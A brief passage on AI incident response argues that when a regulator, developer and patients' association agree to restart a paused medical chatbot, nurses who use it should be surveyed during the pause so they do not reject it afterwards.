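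The same could happen in an AI incident. Suppose a regulator, a developer and a patients' association agree overnight on when to switch a medical chatbot back on. The nurses who work with it may refuse to use it if nobody has consulted them, so a negotiation that saved hours could lead to weeks of delay on the wards. A short survey of the staff during the pause would be an easy precaution.
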